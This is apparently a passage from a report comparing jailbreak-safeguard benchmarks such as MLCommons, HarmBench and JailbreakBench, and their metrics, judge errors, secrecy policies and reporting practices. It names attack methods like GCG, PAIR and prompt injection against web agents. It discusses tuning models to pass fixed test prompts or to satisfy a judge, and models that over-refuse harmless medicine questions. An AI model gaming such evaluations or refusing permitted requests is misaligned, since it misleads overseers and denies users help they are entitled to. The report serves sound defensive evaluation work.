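The gap is the share of requests that an attack turns from safe to unsafe, minus the share that it turns from unsafe to safe, so it can be negative even when attacks produce new harmful output. Hong and colleagues report the two shares separately. For Ministral-8B they were 8.7% and 38.9%, and reporting only the gap of about −30 points would leave out the 8.7% of requests for which an attack produced new harmful output. MLCommons has the paired answers needed to publish both shares, which would make its negative gaps easier to interpret.

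A smaller gap also doesn't mean that a model is safer. A model whose unsafe rate rises from 20% to 22% has a gap of only 2 points, but it gives unsafe answers more often in both conditions than a model whose rate rises from 2% to 12%, a gap of 10 points. MLCommons therefore also grades each model on its unsafe rate. Most grades are relative to a reference model's rate. "Very Good" means at most half that rate, and "Poor" means at least three times that rate. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of no more than 0.1%, so a single unsafe answer to the 264 plain requests rules it out.

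#### The judges' errors

To check the judges, MLCommons collected 859 answers and had people label them. Nine people labelled the first 40, and one person labelled the rest. For the first 40, the reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. Compared with the human labels, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues chose this combination because they considered a missed unsafe answer worse than a false alarm. They say both error rates are above their target.

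These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judges had wrongly flagged 37.9% of all safe answers, even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would have had an unsafe rate of about 38%, but the overall rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judges must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the main test than in the labelled set, perhaps because the main test contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

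False alarms could also create a gap where none exists. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are unsafe, both for plain requests and for attacks, and that the judges catch all of them. If the judges also wrongly flag 1% of the safe answers to plain requests and 9% of the safe answers to attacks, the measured unsafe rate will be 10.9% for plain requests and 18.1% for attacks. These figures are invented, but Maple and colleagues say that answers to attacks are harder to judge. Labelling a sample of answers from each condition would show whether this happened.

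Grading relative to a reference model removes some of the grading error that affects all models alike. It does not help if the judges make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's, and readers could not detect this from the grades alone.

Qwen2.5-7B may also have been tested unfairly, because it was one of the eight models tested and one attack used it to write prompts. The researchers noticed this overlap only afterwards. They kept the result, calculated that the overlap could not have changed the model's grade, and plan to check for such cases before future tests.

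#### Why MLCommons keeps the attacks secret

MLCommons publishes its methods, scoring rules, overall results for each model and the judges' error rates. It withholds the attack prompts and code, the names of the specific attacks, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. Maple and colleagues give two reasons. Published attacks would help people misuse models, especially open models, which nobody can fix once people have downloaded them. Developers could also train their models against the exact prompts, or tune them to satisfy the judge, and get better scores without making the models safer.

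Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, this has included one member organisation reviewing the attack code. MLCommons is also withholding each model's results on each hazard for now, partly because it cannot yet give margins of error that include the judges' mistakes. It expects never to publish individual models' results on indiscriminate weapons, but it plans to publish those on child sexual exploitation because child-safety experts said the figures would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

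### Official guidance and laboratories' own tests

Governments have mostly told developers how to organise safeguard testing, without prescribing a test. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI testing body, recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the planned safeguards. These include measures that limit who can use the system and measures that keep protection effective over time, as well as filters and refusal training.
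3. Gather evidence, such as attacks by experts, tests on existing sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular retesting, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

The first step is especially useful, because a low ASR means little until the developer says which attacker it applies to. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, also from the institute, contains an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It connects test results to the decision to release a model. But two developers could follow all of this advice and each produce a well-organised case, and customers still couldn't compare their systems if the developers had used different attacks, requests and judges.

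More technical guidance tends to leave out safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models, and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming.

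NIST has also proposed a better statistical method for reporting uncertainty, using results from 22 models on three tests of general ability. The method could help evaluate defences too, because it can separate differences between models from differences between questions. Evaluators would first have to deal with the judge's errors, which are a much smaller problem in tests with known correct answers.

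NIST's newer projects differ in how comparable their results would be. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on a single general one. That is sensible for an organisation with one chatbot, but it would produce more results that nobody else can compare. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a programme that tests different models on the same data, which is kept hidden so that developers cannot train on it. The programme starts with models that process images and text, not with safeguards.

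Laboratories have sometimes used shared benchmarks. Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the early users of JailbreakBench, according to Chao and colleagues. But Anthropic counted serious attacks on its classifiers, while Google measured its probes' errors in detecting requests about cyberattacks. Each measure suited the company's own decision, but the two can't be compared with each other or converted into a Resilience Gap.

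MLCommons has so far left out models that companies offer only as a hosted service, because the terms of service may forbid this kind of testing and MLCommons could not stop a provider from keeping copies of the secret prompts. The first release therefore includes open models from Google and OpenAI, but none of those companies' closed models and nothing from Anthropic. MLCommons plans to add closed models later.

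### How well the protocols deal with the main difficulties

#### Testing a defence or a whole system

HarmBench and the MLCommons benchmark mainly compare models, but a developer deciding whether to add Llama Guard needs to know how much that one change would help. MLCommons points out that its benchmark works on any system that accepts text, including a model with guardrails, and expects such systems to do better. However, version 1.0 tested only models without added guardrails.

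The benchmark would be more useful for comparing defences if somebody ran it on the same model with and without each one. Even then, the Resilience Gap would be the wrong figure for ranking them. Here is an invented example:

| System | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| With defence A | 1% | 20% | 19 points |
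| With defence B | 14% | 20% | 6 points |

Both defences cut the unsafe rate under attack by 10 points. Defence B has a much smaller gap only because it makes the model less safe when no attack is used. RPO and SmoothLLM had this effect in Hong and colleagues' study.

The MLCommons benchmark also has no harmless requests, so it cannot detect a model that refuses everything. Maple and colleagues respond that people should read its scores alongside scores for the model's general abilities. Those scores would expose a model that is useless for most tasks, but might miss one that answers exam questions well and refuses harmless questions about medicines. Maple and colleagues are considering a separate test of whether models refuse because of the harmful content or just because a prompt looks like a jailbreak.

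#### Single messages of text

Most of the protocols cover attacks in a single text message. HarmBench adds images. Xu and colleagues included some attacks spread over several messages, as did Wang, Ji and colleagues. MLCommons and Hong and colleagues left out such attacks, and both describe this as a limit of the current version rather than of the approach.

Leaving out longer conversations matters because the few results for them are among the worst for defences. It may also favour some defences over others, since a filter that reads one message at a time is at no disadvantage when each attack has only one message.

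Agents also need different measures. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a test of prompt injection against agents that use the web. It measures separately how often attacks divert an agent from its task and how often the agent completes the attacker's goal. A defence could do badly on the first measure and well on the second, and a single attack success rate (ASR) would hide the difference.

#### Going out of date

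Models, attacks and defences change within months. JailbreakBench's four original targets were Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are all now old. One popular jailbreak template worked for 90% of requests on Vicuna and for none on the two GPT models. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so well known. MLCommons lost two of its ten models before it could test them, and could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the papers that introduced its attacks.

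The protocols' developers say they will keep updating them. Chao and colleagues described JailbreakBench as a first step and planned to add models and retest closed ones, and MLCommons is already working on version 1.1 of its benchmark. But each update makes new results harder to compare with old ones. The average gap in MLCommons's results fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn that the drop is not evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judges all changed.

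Running a few of the same models through both versions of the test would show how much of a change in scores comes from the test. Exam boards do something similar when they reuse some questions from one year to the next.

#### Training to the test

Once a test is public, developers can train their models on it, either deliberately or accidentally when they collect text from the web. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on their 410 test requests or on others with the same meaning. Chao and colleagues forbid submitters from using the judge and reserve the right to check suspicious entries by hand. These rules depend heavily on honesty, and they cannot prevent accidental training by a company that doesn't know what is in its training data.

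A benchmark can also reward narrow training even if everyone follows its rules. Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 against GCG, whose attack success rate was 5.9% on R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. A benchmark consisting mostly of attacks like GCG would therefore make R2D2 look much safer than it is.

Secret prompts solve part of this problem. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, but the plain requests in version 1.0 came from its public practice set. A model that had learned to refuse those requests could have a lower unsafe rate on them, and therefore a larger Resilience Gap. MLCommons plans to take the requests from a private set in future. Another option is to keep generating new prompts, as the JBDistill method does, though each new set may be easier or harder than the last.

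#### Openness and misuse

Chao and colleagues disagree with MLCommons most about whether to publish attacks. Chao and colleagues released theirs after showing them to leading AI companies, arguing that the code for most attacks is already public, that most of the harmful information is available through search engines, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models.

The second reason is stronger for some requests than for others. One of the HarmBench researchers took 20 requests from each of three sets and searched Google for ten minutes per request. The researcher found what was needed for 50% of the AdvBench requests, but for none of the HarmBench requests that came with detailed background material. A prompt that gets a model to answer one of these HarmBench requests gives an attacker something that a quick search would not.

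The third reason conflicts with using the same prompts as a test. If developers train on those prompts, as Chao and colleagues hope, a low ASR on them no longer shows that a model can resist new ones.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from rerunning MLCommons's attacks, trying a better judge on the answers or finding mistakes like the Qwen overlap by themselves. They have to trust MLCommons and the auditors it approves. Secrecy seems easier to justify for a test that companies may use to choose products, because the incentive to cheat is strong. For a research paper about a new defence, openness is usually more valuable, since other researchers need the details to find the defence's weaknesses. Benchmark maintainers could also release attacks once they have replaced them, so that outsiders could check old results without spoiling the current test.

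### What a defence paper should report

No single protocol solves all of these problems, but researchers could make their results much easier to compare without waiting for one. A paper on a new defence should report:

1. **The claim.** Say which harms the defence should prevent and which attackers it should stop. Include their access to the model, their knowledge of the defence and their budget.
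2. **The defence.** Give the exact version, all thresholds and instructions, any additional models, and whether it reads prompts, answers or hidden states.
3. **The target model.** Give the exact version, system prompt, temperature and maximum answer length, and the test date for a hosted model.
4. **The requests.** Say where they came from, how the researchers chose them, whether they removed duplicates, and whether they used any of them to develop the defence.
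5. **The attacks.** Name the version, helper model and number of attempts. Include attacks that the researchers adapted to the defence, and at least one that spreads over several messages if the product allows conversations.
6. **Four unsafe rates.** Measure plain and attacked requests, each with and without the defence. Say whether each rate counts attempts or requests, and give plain requests as many attempts as the attack gets.
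7. **Changes in both directions.** Report how many answers the defence made safe and how many it made harmful, as well as the difference.
8. **The judge.** Give its version and instructions, and say whether it saw the original request, the rewritten one or neither. Have people label a sample of answers with the defence and a sample without it, including some that the judge called safe.
9. **Harmless use.** Count refusals on ordinary requests and on harmless ones that look harmful, and check the quality of the answers that users do receive.
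10. **Cost.** Report the added delay, memory and tokens, and the hardware.
11. **Uncertainty.** Give the number of requests and repeated runs, with margins of error. Say whether those margins include the judge's mistakes.
12. **The raw results.** Release every answer and verdict with its settings. If the material is too dangerous to publish, let independent researchers inspect it under controlled conditions.
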